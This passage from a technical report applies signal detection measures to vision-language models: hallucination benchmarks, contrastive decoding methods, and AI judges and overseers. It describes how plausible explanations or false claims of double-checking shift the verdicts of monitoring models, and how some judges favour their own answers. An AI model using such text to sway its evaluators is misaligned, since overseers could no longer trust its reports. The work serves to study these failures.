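| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| Close calls become yes | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | 0.35 |
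| **GQA, adversarial** | | | | | | |
| No remedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Close calls become yes | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% | 1.69 | −0.58 |

On COCO, VCD raised accuracy while nearly quadrupling the rate of hallucinations. Accuracy rose because the model had been so biased towards no that the extra hits outnumbered the extra false alarms. On GQA, a similar shift towards yes moved a model that was already biased towards yes further from neutral, with almost no change in d'.

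The figures also contradict the idea that noise brings out hallucinations. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from the noisy COCO images alone, its accuracy was 76.7% and its yes-rate 28.2%. That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, lower than the 2.1% for clean images, while hits fell from 76.3% to 54.9%. Noise made the model overlook objects that were there, not invent new ones. (Some caution is in order, since the same table credits another method's altered input with 79.0% accuracy at a yes-rate of 23.6%, which is impossible on a balanced test.)

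The same calculation separates the two sources of gain when answers are sampled. These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random COCO version, with d' and c again calculated for this report.

| | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 39.8% | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% | 39.8% | 2.39 | 0.51 |
| Sampling with full VCD | 87.8% | 46.4% | 2.37 | 0.18 |

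The constraint raises d' because it removes some of the randomness from the answers. Adding the contrast then moves the threshold without changing d'. Yin and colleagues wrote that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain under sampling, which fits the results on the popular and adversarial versions of GQA. Here, the constraint accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points, and the shift in threshold accounts for the rest. Greedy decoding without any remedy still has the highest d', at 2.75.

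A comparison with sampled answers therefore makes any method that includes the constraint look better than it is. Papers continued to make such comparisons after the critique appeared. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) sampled its answers, used the same constraint and reported large gains over regular decoding on POPE.

### No gain, or a loss?

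On the random COCO version, d' fell from 2.75 to 2.46 under VCD. With 1,500 questions of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. But comparing the two values relies on the equal-width assumption, and without that assumption both results can lie on one ROC curve. Under VCD, z(H) rises by 0.32 and z(F) by 0.61, a slope of about 0.52. If the evidence varied about twice as much for present objects as for absent ones, moving the threshold would produce both results without any change in discrimination. Greater variation is plausible because present objects range from a bus that fills the frame to a half-hidden spoon.

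The adversarial COCO version supports the same conclusion. VCD moved the yes-rate from 42.6% to 53.1%, closer to half, but accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.9%. This seems odd if balanced answers are the ideal, as Yin and colleagues suggest. The slope between these two results is about 0.60, and on a curve with that slope, accuracy peaks when the model answers yes to about 44% of the questions, close to its original rate of 42.6%.

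The rule for close calls offers another check because it does little except lower the threshold, so its result should lie on the model's original curve. On the random version, it gives 83.8% hits with 4.6% false alarms. VCD's hit rate is only 1.2 points higher, while its false-alarm rate is 3.2 points higher. One curve could pass through all three results, but it would have to flatten abruptly. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that VCD made discrimination somewhat worse, so it is safer to conclude only that VCD didn't improve it.

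*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested this by replacing the contrast with one constant, added to the yes/no margin of every question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO versions of POPE, the best constant was 0.84, which lowers the threshold for answering yes to a probability of about 30%. Accuracy rose from 85.49% with greedy decoding to 86.86%, compared with 85.89% for the best contrastive method. The constant was chosen on the test questions themselves, which gave it an advantage, but a single number is unlikely to overfit thousands of questions by much.

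### CONCOR

Other versions of contrastive decoding may do better than VCD. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four methods that differ in what they subtract. VCD uses a noisy image. ICD keeps the image but tells the model that it is a confused object detector. SID keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention inside the model, and AvisC keeps only the parts that receive unusually high attention.

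The researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three COCO versions of POPE, with sampled answers. The d' and c in the table were calculated for this report from the researchers' hit and false-alarm rates.

| | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 | 0.28 |
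| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 | 0.38 |

AvisC is the clearest improvement, with more hits and fewer false alarms. SID has the highest accuracy, but Chen and colleagues attribute its result, like VCD's, to a bias towards yes because hits and false alarms both increased. Separating d' from c shows a difference between the two cases. VCD's change has a slope of 0.53, about the same as on the random COCO version, so a shift in threshold is enough to explain it. A threshold shift alone would explain SID's change only if the slope were 2.5, far above any other seen for this model. SID's threshold did shift, but its d' also seems to have risen slightly. "Bias" towards yes is also a misleading description of the shift, since SID still answers yes to fewer than half the questions.

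These differences in d' are small. The three versions of POPE reuse the same questions about present objects, so only 1,500 of the 4,500 are distinct. The uncertainty in the difference between two methods is therefore about ±0.12 if their errors are independent. SID's gain of 0.08 could be chance, and AvisC's gain of 0.13 is borderline. Sampling also complicates the comparison, because a method that makes answers less random will raise d'. Yin and colleagues' results with greedy decoding for the same model, averaged over the three versions, give a d' of 2.34 without any remedy, higher than all five values in the table.

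### A measure without yes and no

Chen and colleagues also built a test in which a tendency to say yes can't improve a model's score. For each of 2,000 COCO photographs, the model chooses which of five objects is visible. Only one is present, and the other four include objects that often appear in similar scenes. The researchers rotate the options through the five answer letters and average the results, which cancels any preference for a letter.

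They then compare the scores of a present object g and an absent object h before the plausibility constraint can discard any options. If Δ is an object's score with the normal input minus its score with the altered input, the contrastive grounding margin is

margin(g, h) = Δ(g) − Δ(h)

A positive margin means that the contrast favours the object that is really there. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out.

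| | Mean margin | Share of questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The margins rank the four methods in the same order as d' on POPE, whereas POPE accuracy puts SID first and ICD last. The agreement with d' suggests that the small differences in d' may be real. SID is risky because it spoiled 81 correct answers in this test while correcting 288 wrong ones, and tripling the contrast made its results worse. ICD spoiled only eight correct answers, and its accuracy improved with a stronger contrast.

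Still, the margin can be positive even when the contrast adds no information. If the altered input gave every object the same score, the margin would equal the model's original preference for g over h, and would be positive whenever the model was already right. The contrast would strengthen existing preferences without changing the most likely answer. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers in this test too, so part of the rise in accuracy may come from less randomness. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much.

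### Which way the answers flip

Shin (2026), in *BTS*, made that comparison for two kinds of contrast on POPE and counted the answers that changed in each direction. One kind subtracts the scores for a noisy image, as VCD does. The other subtracts the scores the model gives when it has only the text. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,400 adversarial questions, with d' and c calculated here assuming that half the answers are yes.

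| | Accuracy | No to yes | Yes to no | False alarms | Misses | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.6% | – | – | 141 | 253 | 1.99 | 0.19 |
| Noisy image | 80.7% | 131 | 42 | 220 | 243 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| No image | 84.5% | 22 | 32 | 125 | 247 | 2.08 | 0.22 |

With the noisy image, three times as many answers flipped to yes as to no, for a net 79 more false alarms and only 10 fewer misses. A shift in threshold alone would have prevented more misses for that many added false alarms, so discrimination fell in this set-up. However, Shin did not tune the noise and used less of it than Leng and colleagues did on POPE. Removing the image flipped fewer answers, in both directions, and reduced both false alarms and misses. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

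That gain did not carry over to every model. On LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model in the same family, removing the image changed 69 answers across the three versions, all from no to yes. Accuracy on the random version rose from 89.9% to 91.1%, but false alarms also rose, from 6 to 10 in 1,000 questions. Shin warns against reading this as a reduction in hallucination. As before, a lower threshold could produce the slope between the two results, which is about 0.6.

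Captioning tests for hallucination without yes-or-no questions, so a model cannot favour yes. Shin found that neither kind of contrast reduced hallucinations in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the image even increased the share of mentioned objects that were invented, from 25.7% to 28.2%. Yin and colleagues had found much the same with greedy decoding, where VCD raised the share of captions containing an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

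## Do evaluators that check other models' answers fail by discrimination or by threshold?

In POPE, a model answers a question about an image. An evaluator instead reads an answer that another model has proposed, often with reasons attached, and those reasons may sway it regardless of what the image shows. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) to measure this effect. They kept the image, question and proposed answer the same and varied only the explanation, so any change in the verdict beyond random variation must come from the explanation.

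### How JUPE works

The questions come from six existing datasets of charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. The researchers took about 300 questions from each and tried them on several models. They dropped every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended thinking or flagged for a poor image, ambiguous wording or a faulty reference answer, so a strong model could answer all the remaining questions. For the main set, they sampled 180 of these and had a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, answer them. It got 84 right and 96 wrong.

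Fourteen models then judged these answers without seeing a reference answer. Eight were open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and six were proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, run at their lowest reasoning settings. Each judge chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and both "incorrect" labels counted as rejections.

The judges saw each answer with no explanation and with three kinds of plausible explanation: a plain justification written after the fact, the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer, and an argument rewritten in 41 styles to be more persuasive. The two controls were an empty explanation, made up of generic text that could accompany any answer, and a mismatched explanation, made up of reasoning about a different question from the same field.

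### The threshold moved

In the table, as before, a positive c means that judges are reluctant to reject; Cai and colleagues use the opposite sign. The rates are averages over the 14 judges, and d' and c are calculated from those averages.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
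| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | −0.38 |

Plausible explanations lowered judges' rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by 10.7 to 11.6 points for right answers. When Cai and colleagues also calculated the shift for each judge before averaging, c rose by 0.39 with either plain justifications or persuasive arguments and by 0.45 with chains of thought. All three confidence intervals exclude zero. Mean d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could easily be chance. Persuasive wording made no difference on average, and the styles that raters found most rhetorical misled judges no more than the others.

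The controls show that judges react to the content of an explanation. Empty text made them slightly more inclined to reject answers. Mismatched text made them reject more than half of the correct answers, again with no change in d'. Their instructions were to assess the final answer, so they should have accepted a correct answer even with an irrelevant explanation.

Accuracy barely reflected this, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% with plausible explanations. With plain justifications, the average judge caught 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but wrongly rejected 9 fewer of the 84 right ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy also had little room to change, because at a d' of 0.54 even the best threshold would give only about 61%, and rejecting every answer would give 53%.

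### Poor discrimination on hard items

Before they saw any explanation, the judges already missed 58% of the wrong answers. A neutral threshold would have reduced this to about 39%, but it would also have raised false alarms to 39%. On this set, poor discrimination is therefore at least as serious a problem as the threshold. Discrimination was poor partly because the questions were hard. A fairly capable model often got them wrong, and the judges themselves answered only 52.1% of them correctly.

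The shift in threshold also appears where judges discriminate well. Cai and colleagues built a second set from 120 questions about everyday photographs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tested 12 of the judges on it. When plain justifications were added, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell from 73.0% to 57.5%, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. Calculated from these averages, d' was 1.71 without justifications and 1.94 with them, while c rose from 0.24 to 0.78, a larger shift than in the main set. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer raised c further, to 0.90, even though the box marked the wrong object whenever the answer was wrong.

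A third set contains 70 easy questions, each with a wrong answer that GPT-5.4 mini produced on purpose. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when a persuasive one was, so an explanation can mislead judges even about questions they can usually answer. Because the set contains no right answers, it has no false-alarm rate, and d' and c can't be calculated. A threshold shift as large as the one in the main set would have lowered the rejection rate from 84% to about 72%, so a shift alone could explain the fall to 77%, without any loss of discrimination.

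To test how much the judges relied on the image, the researchers replaced it with a blank one for 11 judges. Discrimination fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. Without an explanation, d' calculated from the average rates was 0.46 with the real image and 0.14 with the blank one. The judges were therefore using the image, though not very well. Plain justifications raised c by 0.48 with the real image and by 0.61 with the blank one, so the shift doesn't depend on anything in the picture.

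### What the averages hide

Almost all of the shift came from the open models. This table averages the d' and c of individual judges in each group.

| | d', no explanation | d', plain justification | c, no explanation | c, plain justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary judges | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Eight open judges | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Even without explanations, the proprietary judges were nearly as reluctant to reject answers as the open judges became with them, so they may only look resistant to explanations. They also discriminated better, though a d' of 0.91 still leaves many errors at any threshold.

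Two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more reluctant to reject. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, c fell by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of explanation except the mismatched one. This included empty text, so support for the answer seems to have made no difference to this judge. GPT-5.6 Luna's threshold also changed little, but its d' rose from 0.17 to 0.67 with plain justifications. Empty text also raised its d' by 0.29, so the content of the explanations can't account for the whole gain. On the everyday photographs, however, Luna did become more reluctant to reject.

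Among the other judges, d' rose for some and fell for others. For example, it fell by 0.28 for Gemini 3 Flash with plain justifications and rose by 0.66 for Gemma 3-27B with chains of thought. With 96 wrong and 84 right answers, a change in one judge's d' must reach roughly 0.6 to stand out from chance, if the errors in the two conditions are independent. Only Gemma's gain is that large, and one such result among 42 comparisons is not surprising. The mean change is also uncertain. For plain justifications, its 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.26, which is wide relative to the baseline d' of about 0.6.

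If explanations only moved the threshold, borderline rejections would flip first and the most confident ones last. Given how often each judge used each of the four labels, such a shift would turn about 12 to 15% of "definitely incorrect" verdicts on wrong answers into acceptances. The actual figure was 36 to 39%, compared with 10% for empty text. Explanations must therefore have changed how strong the evidence seemed for individual answers, and by different amounts. These changes roughly cancelled out in d'.

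The effect persisted under several changes to the procedure. Explanations by Gemini 3 Flash worked almost as well as those by GPT-5.4 mini. In tests on six open judges, the effect remained when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and it grew when the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into one response, which is how most models present their work. Warnings in the prompt helped only some judges.

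### When more explanation leads to more rejection

Text attached to an answer can also make evaluators stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers in a task without images. An assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, such as price and service, and the overseer checks the recommendation against customer reviews. In the flawed cases, the restaurant fails one criterion, and the overseer is always shown a review that reveals the failure. There were 19 such tasks and 4,551 usable verdicts.

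The researchers varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant supposedly took. It ranged from no trace to a detailed walkthrough in which the assistant explicitly said it had double-checked the criterion at issue. In flawed cases, that claim was false.

The false claim did not make overseers miss flaws. Hits rose from 98.6% with no trace to 100% with the most elaborate one, while false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Pooled over the five models, the threshold c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 (with the same sign convention as here), and discrimination, d', rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The threshold moved 0.64 towards rejection, whereas in JUPE it moved about 0.4 towards acceptance.

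The direction of this shift is more certain than its size. With hits so close to 100%, c depends heavily on a few misses, and there were about four without a trace and none with the most elaborate trace. The false alarms alone imply a shift of about 0.53. With such high hit rates, the study also can't show whether traces affect discrimination when flaws are hard to find.

Some of the false alarms arose because the main version didn't state which restaurant each review described. About 60% of the reasons given for false alarms mentioned this, and labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with labels, three open-weight models raised more false alarms as the trace grew longer. Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose the most, from 25% to 65%. The rates for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus barely changed. Similarly, the proprietary judges in JUPE shifted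 less than the open ones.

The thresholds moved in opposite directions in the two studies, which differ in too many ways to identify the cause. JUPE's explanations rely on what the image supposedly shows, and its judges often could not check them. The traces in Chen and colleagues' study mostly state that checks took place, and the overseers had the relevant evidence in writing. Chen and colleagues also told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Plausibly, an explanation lowers suspicion when it seems to supply evidence and raises it when it adds claims that need evidence. The results for JUPE's mismatched explanations fit this idea, but testing it would require an experiment that varies the instructions and the kind of text separately.

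### Finding the wrong words in a caption

Some evaluators mark the exact words in a caption that the image contradicts. Benchmarks for this task usually report precision, the share of marked words that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong words that the evaluator marks. Recall is the hit rate, but precision cannot replace the false-alarm rate because it also depends on how common errors are. Suppose an evaluator marks half of the wrong words and 2% of the correct ones. Its precision is 34% if 2% of all words are wrong, but 74% if 10% are, although d' and c are the same in both cases. *HalluScope* (2026) also scores its detectors by F1, as POPE does, and by the overlap between marked and wrong passages.

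The results can still suggest which kind of error is involved. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 captions by Gemini 3 Pro, averaging over 200 words, and had people mark the errors. A second version has errors planted in the corrected captions, excluding those that a language model could spot without the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66% of the planted wrong words with 76% precision, but only 12% of the real ones with 16% precision.

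A higher threshold would lower recall but normally raise precision. Here both fell, which suggests that the models are worse at telling real errors from correct text. Rarer errors could explain some of the drop in precision, but not the drop in recall. The same reasoning applies to VCD, the contrastive decoding method discussed in the previous section. Adding it to Qwen3-VL-8B lowered recall on planted errors from 47% to 9% and precision from 45% to 25%, so VCD did more than raise the model's threshold for reporting errors.

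*HalDec-Bench* (2025) removes the threshold from part of the task by telling the evaluator that a sentence contains a hallucination and asking it to locate the error. A high threshold for flagging errors therefore can't cause an evaluator to fail this test. Skill at detecting hallucinations doesn't guarantee skill at locating them. GPT-4o mini located them better than a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, although the Qwen model was better at deciding whether a sentence contained one.

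On the benchmark, GPT-4o also gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than Llama 4's wrong sentences. Its scores for its own right and wrong sentences differed little, which points to poor discrimination. JUPE's data suggest that leniency towards one's own work can also come from a higher threshold. GPT-5.4 mini had a c of 1.20 on its own answers and 0.83 on Gemini 3 Flash's, while Gemini 3 Flash had a c of about 1.4 on its own answers and 0.89 on GPT-5.4 mini's. Since each judge was more lenient with its own answers, a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't easily explain both results. However, the set of Gemini answers has only 100 items, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

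### Finding defects in generated images

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for 20 vision-language models that look for obvious defects in generated images, such as an extra finger or an impossible reflection. People selected 475 images with a clear defect, and 356 ordinary photographs serve as the defect-free images. Human raters got almost every item right. The table applies the standard correction for extreme rates to five of the models.

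| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 87.6% | 2.45 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 31.7% | 78.6% | 1.56 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 78.3% | 2.45 | −1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 70.0% | 2.93 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 45.5% | 1.32 | 2.33 |

The two Gemini models have the same d', so the nine-point gap in accuracy comes from their thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro flags half the real photographs. Gemma-4-31B is just as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro but discriminates much less well. Claude Opus 4.6 misses over half the defects, yet it may discriminate as well as either Gemini model. Its d' is uncertain because it raised no false alarms, but it would be 2.3 even with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, about the highest the data allow. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives only 0.7, so its discrimination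 could be anywhere from poor to fairly good.

These differences in threshold are much larger than the shifts that explanations caused in JUPE. Developers also move the threshold on purpose. *ArtifactLens* (2026), for instance, includes prompts that instruct the evaluator to flag an image when in doubt.

However, the d' values probably overstate how well the models detect defects. All the flawed images are generated and all the sound ones are real photographs, so a model could do well by recognizing generated images without finding any defect. The prompt even includes an instruction to treat real photographs as free of defects. A fairer comparison would use sound generated images. The benchmark includes the original versions of 119 generated images that the researchers later edited to add a defect, but they don't ask models whether these originals contain a defect, since they may have other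 flaws.

It does include three follow-up questions about them: which part of the image is defective, which box contains the defect and which description fits. Each question has a "none of these" option, which is the right answer for the unedited images. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that option all three times for 96% of the real photographs but for only 0.8% of the unedited generated images. Its perfect record on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat generated images that have no defects.

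The threshold also depends heavily on the form of the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether there was a defect, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed 93% of the real photographs. But it answered "none of these" to all three follow-up questions for only 16% of them, so it often picked out a defect in a photograph it had passed.

A model can flag a flawed image without finding the defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly all the flawed images but answered all four questions correctly for only 53% of them. For about 15% of the flawed images, Qwen3.5-397B answered no when asked whether there was a defect, but then chose the right part, box and description. Guessing would get all three follow-ups right less than 1% of the time. But the options may have drawn its attention to the defect, so these answers don't establish that it had noticed the defect when it passed the image.

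## Does a shifted threshold prove that the evaluator saw the flaw?

In JUPE, explanations raised the judges' c and left their average d' about the same. But a misreading of the image can change only c, and a fault of judgment can lower d', so the two measures don't separate perception from judgment. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges still saw the flaws and had only become less willing to report them.

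Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, makes the inference for a vision-language model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model declared only 27% of the unsafe buildings unsafe and raised no false alarms, which gives a d' of 1.52 and a c of 1.35. Zhou calls d' "perceptual capability" and suspects that the model can recognize damage but demands too much evidence. To change this, Zhou added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity. Hits rose to 76%, c fell by 1.52 and d' fell by 0.49. (With 65 buildings in the test, the fall in d' could easily be chance, but the fall in c could not.)

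The shift in c doesn't show whether the fear pattern changed what the model registered in the photographs or only how alarmingly it described them, because c would be the same in either case. The change in c was the largest, which suggests that the pattern acted on the model's judgment, but intervening in the perception stage, which comes before the reasoning stage, recovered 94.4% of the effect.

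### An illusion that moves only c

Psychologists have made the same mistake about people. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who saw lines of 5 or 7 cm and judged whether each was long. The apparent length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails added or subtracted 13%. The observers always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm, so the tails could affect only perception.

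The tails changed c but not d'. When the researchers reran the simulation with tails that moved the threshold instead of the apparent length, d' and c were much the same as before. The table gives the rates these settings imply if the tails shift both lines by 0.8 cm, about 13% of 6 cm.

| | Short line looks | Long line looks | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
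| No tails | 5.0 cm | 7.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 79.8% | 20.2% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Tails out | 5.8 cm | 7.8 cm | 6.0 cm | 93.3% | 43.4% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Lower threshold | 5.0 cm | 7.0 cm | 5.2 cm | 93.3% | 43.4% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Tails in | 4.2 cm | 6.2 cm | 6.0 cm | 56.6% | 6.7% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Higher threshold | 5.0 cm | 7.0 cm | 6.8 cm | 56.6% | 6.7% | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The illusion moves the midpoint between the humps, and a change of strategy moves the threshold. Because c reflects only the distance between the midpoint and the threshold, either shift can change it.

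The result depends on both humps moving equally. If the tails changed each line's apparent length by 13%, they would shift the long line more than the short one, and d' would be 1.88 with tails out and 1.45 with tails in. A misreading that affects only flawed outputs also lowers d'. Witt and colleagues say that c then reflects decisions alone, which is true only if c is measured from the middle of the sound hump, as Landy does. If c is measured from the midpoint between the humps, it also changes, by half as much as d'.

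The choice of comparison can reverse the diagnosis. In the sound-induced flash illusion, people who see one flash but hear two beeps often report two flashes. Some researchers compared trials with two beeps to silent trials, found a lower d' and concluded that the illusion was perceptual. Witt and colleagues used the published accuracies to compare two beeps with one beep instead. d' barely differed, at 0.73 and 0.83, but c was −1.04 with two beeps and 0.62 with one. (Their formula for c omits the factor −½, which is included here.) By the usual reasoning, this comparison would make the illusion decisional.

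### A judge that counts one too many

Suppose a judge checks generated images against prompts that ask for at least five candles. Sound images have six candles and flawed ones have four. The judge's count, treated here as continuous, varies around the true number with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge flags an image when the count is below five. It then catches 84% of the flawed images and flags 16% of the sound ones, so d' is 2 and c is 0.

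If the judge now counts one candle too many in every image, it catches only 50% of the flawed images and flags 2% of the sound ones. Its d' is still 2, but its c is 1. The judge seems to have a stricter threshold for flagging, although it is applying the same rule as before to a wrong count. A judge that counted correctly but flagged only images with a count below four would produce the same verdicts.

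The two judges' results differ when the prompt asks for at most five candles, so that images with six are flawed and images with four are sound. The judge that overcounts now flags 98% of the flawed images and half of the sound ones, which gives a c of −1. A judge with a general reluctance to flag would have a positive c on both kinds of prompt.

If the prompt asks for an exact number, the same miscount lowers d' instead. When the prompt asks for exactly five candles, a judge that counts one too many will count six in sound images and five in images that have four. If every flawed image had four candles, the judge would tend to flag the sound images and pass the flawed ones.

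Real models' counting errors are often less regular than this. *CounterCount* (2026) tested vision-language models on 554 pairs of images, one showing the usual number of some feature and the other a different number. Models tended to fall back on the usual number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar bias in counting animals' legs. Telling models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. A judge that counts four legs on every dog will pass the caption "a dog with four legs" for both an ordinary dog and one edited to have five. This error is consistent, but it lowers d' because it shifts the evidence only for the edited picture.

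### How a wandering threshold lowers d'

Conversely, an evaluator's judgment can fail while its perception is sound. Suppose irrelevant text moves a judge's threshold from item to item but doesn't affect how it reads the images. For example, a confident tone might make it more lenient towards one caption, and a spelling mistake might make it stricter towards the next.

Let the evidence e have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for sound outputs and d' for flawed ones. The threshold for each item is t + n, where n follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, and has nothing to do with the evidence or with whether the output is flawed. The judge flags an output when e > t + n, which is the same as e − n > t. Subtracting n leaves the two means where they were but raises the variance from 1 to 1 + s². Therefore

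z(H) = (d' − t) / √(1 + s²)

z(F) = −t / √(1 + s²)

measured d' = z(H) − z(F) = d' / √(1 + s²)

With a d' of 2 and an s of 1, the measured d' is 1.41. If the threshold is neutral on average, accuracy on a balanced test falls from 84% to 76%. The measured c shrinks by the same factor, so it understates a reluctant judge's average reluctance.

*Signal Detection With Criterion Noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) derives a more general version that allows humps of unequal width. Noise in the threshold and noise in the evidence add together, so the formula alone can't separate them. To estimate them separately, the researchers had 19 students study 210 words and then judge groups of one, two or four words. Each group contained only studied words or only new ones. If people average the evidence in a group, its variance should be a quarter as large for four words as for one. Noise in the threshold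 should stay the same, because each group gets a single decision. For 16 of the 19 students, the best-fitting model included threshold noise.

Researchers disagree about how much people's thresholds vary. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed those data, ran a new experiment and found very little threshold noise. Benjamin objected in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that they had designed their experiment on the assumption that ranking tasks are free of bias, and that they had dismissed some models for giving unconventional parameters. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) replied with further analyses. The derivation holds whichever side is right about human memory, but it can't be used to determine how large s is for an AI judge.

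JUPE can't settle whether its judges' thresholds varied from answer to answer. Variation with an s of 0.5 would lower their average d' only from 0.54 to 0.48, which is well within the study's uncertainty. But JUPE's explanations seemed to affect some answers much more than others, as we would expect if the thresholds varied.

Failures of use also lower d'. Suppose a judge with a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold ignores the image on a random 30% of items and passes them because the text reads well. Its hit rate falls from 84% to 59% and its false-alarm rate from 16% to 11%, which gives a d' of 1.45 and a c of 0.50. The judge now seems less able to see flaws and more reluctant to flag them, although it could have read every image as well as before.

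Text-only language models provide a real case. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The models had to say whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average. The answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, which a bias towards one answer can't explain, because it would affect both kinds of text alike. The models had the information but used it badly, and the fault appeared in d'.

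### What d' and c still predict

Separating d' from c is still useful because we can use them to predict how much moving the threshold would help, whatever caused the errors. The candle judge with a c of 1 would return to 84% hits and 16% false alarms if it flagged every count below six, even though it would still miscount. For the judge with the wandering threshold, moving the threshold by the same amount on every item would not raise accuracy above 76% on a balanced test. Witt and colleagues accept that the theory separates discrimination from bias, and object only to inferring the source of a bias from c.

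The prediction applies only to the kind of items tested. If the developer corrects the candle judge by making it flag images more readily on all prompts, it will do worse on prompts for at most five candles, where it already flagged half of the correct images and would now flag 84% of them. Correcting its count instead would fix both tasks.

The cause of a low d' also matters. A developer who treats d' as a measure of perception alone might use more images to train the judge whose threshold varies. Removing the irrelevant text would raise that judge's accuracy from 76% to 84% without changing its perception.

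### Separating the causes

To tell whether a fault lies in perception or judgment, a tester needs a separate measure of what the evaluator read from the image. The tester can ask the evaluator directly about the relevant fact, edit the image and see whether the verdict changes, or examine the model's internal states. Asking the candle judge how many candles are in each image would be enough to expose the overcount.

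This check is still needed when c is 0. Gao (2024) found that people shift their decisional bias to compensate for a sensory one, so a measured bias can be the sum of the two. The candle judge with the corrected rule is an extreme case, since its c is 0 and every count is wrong.

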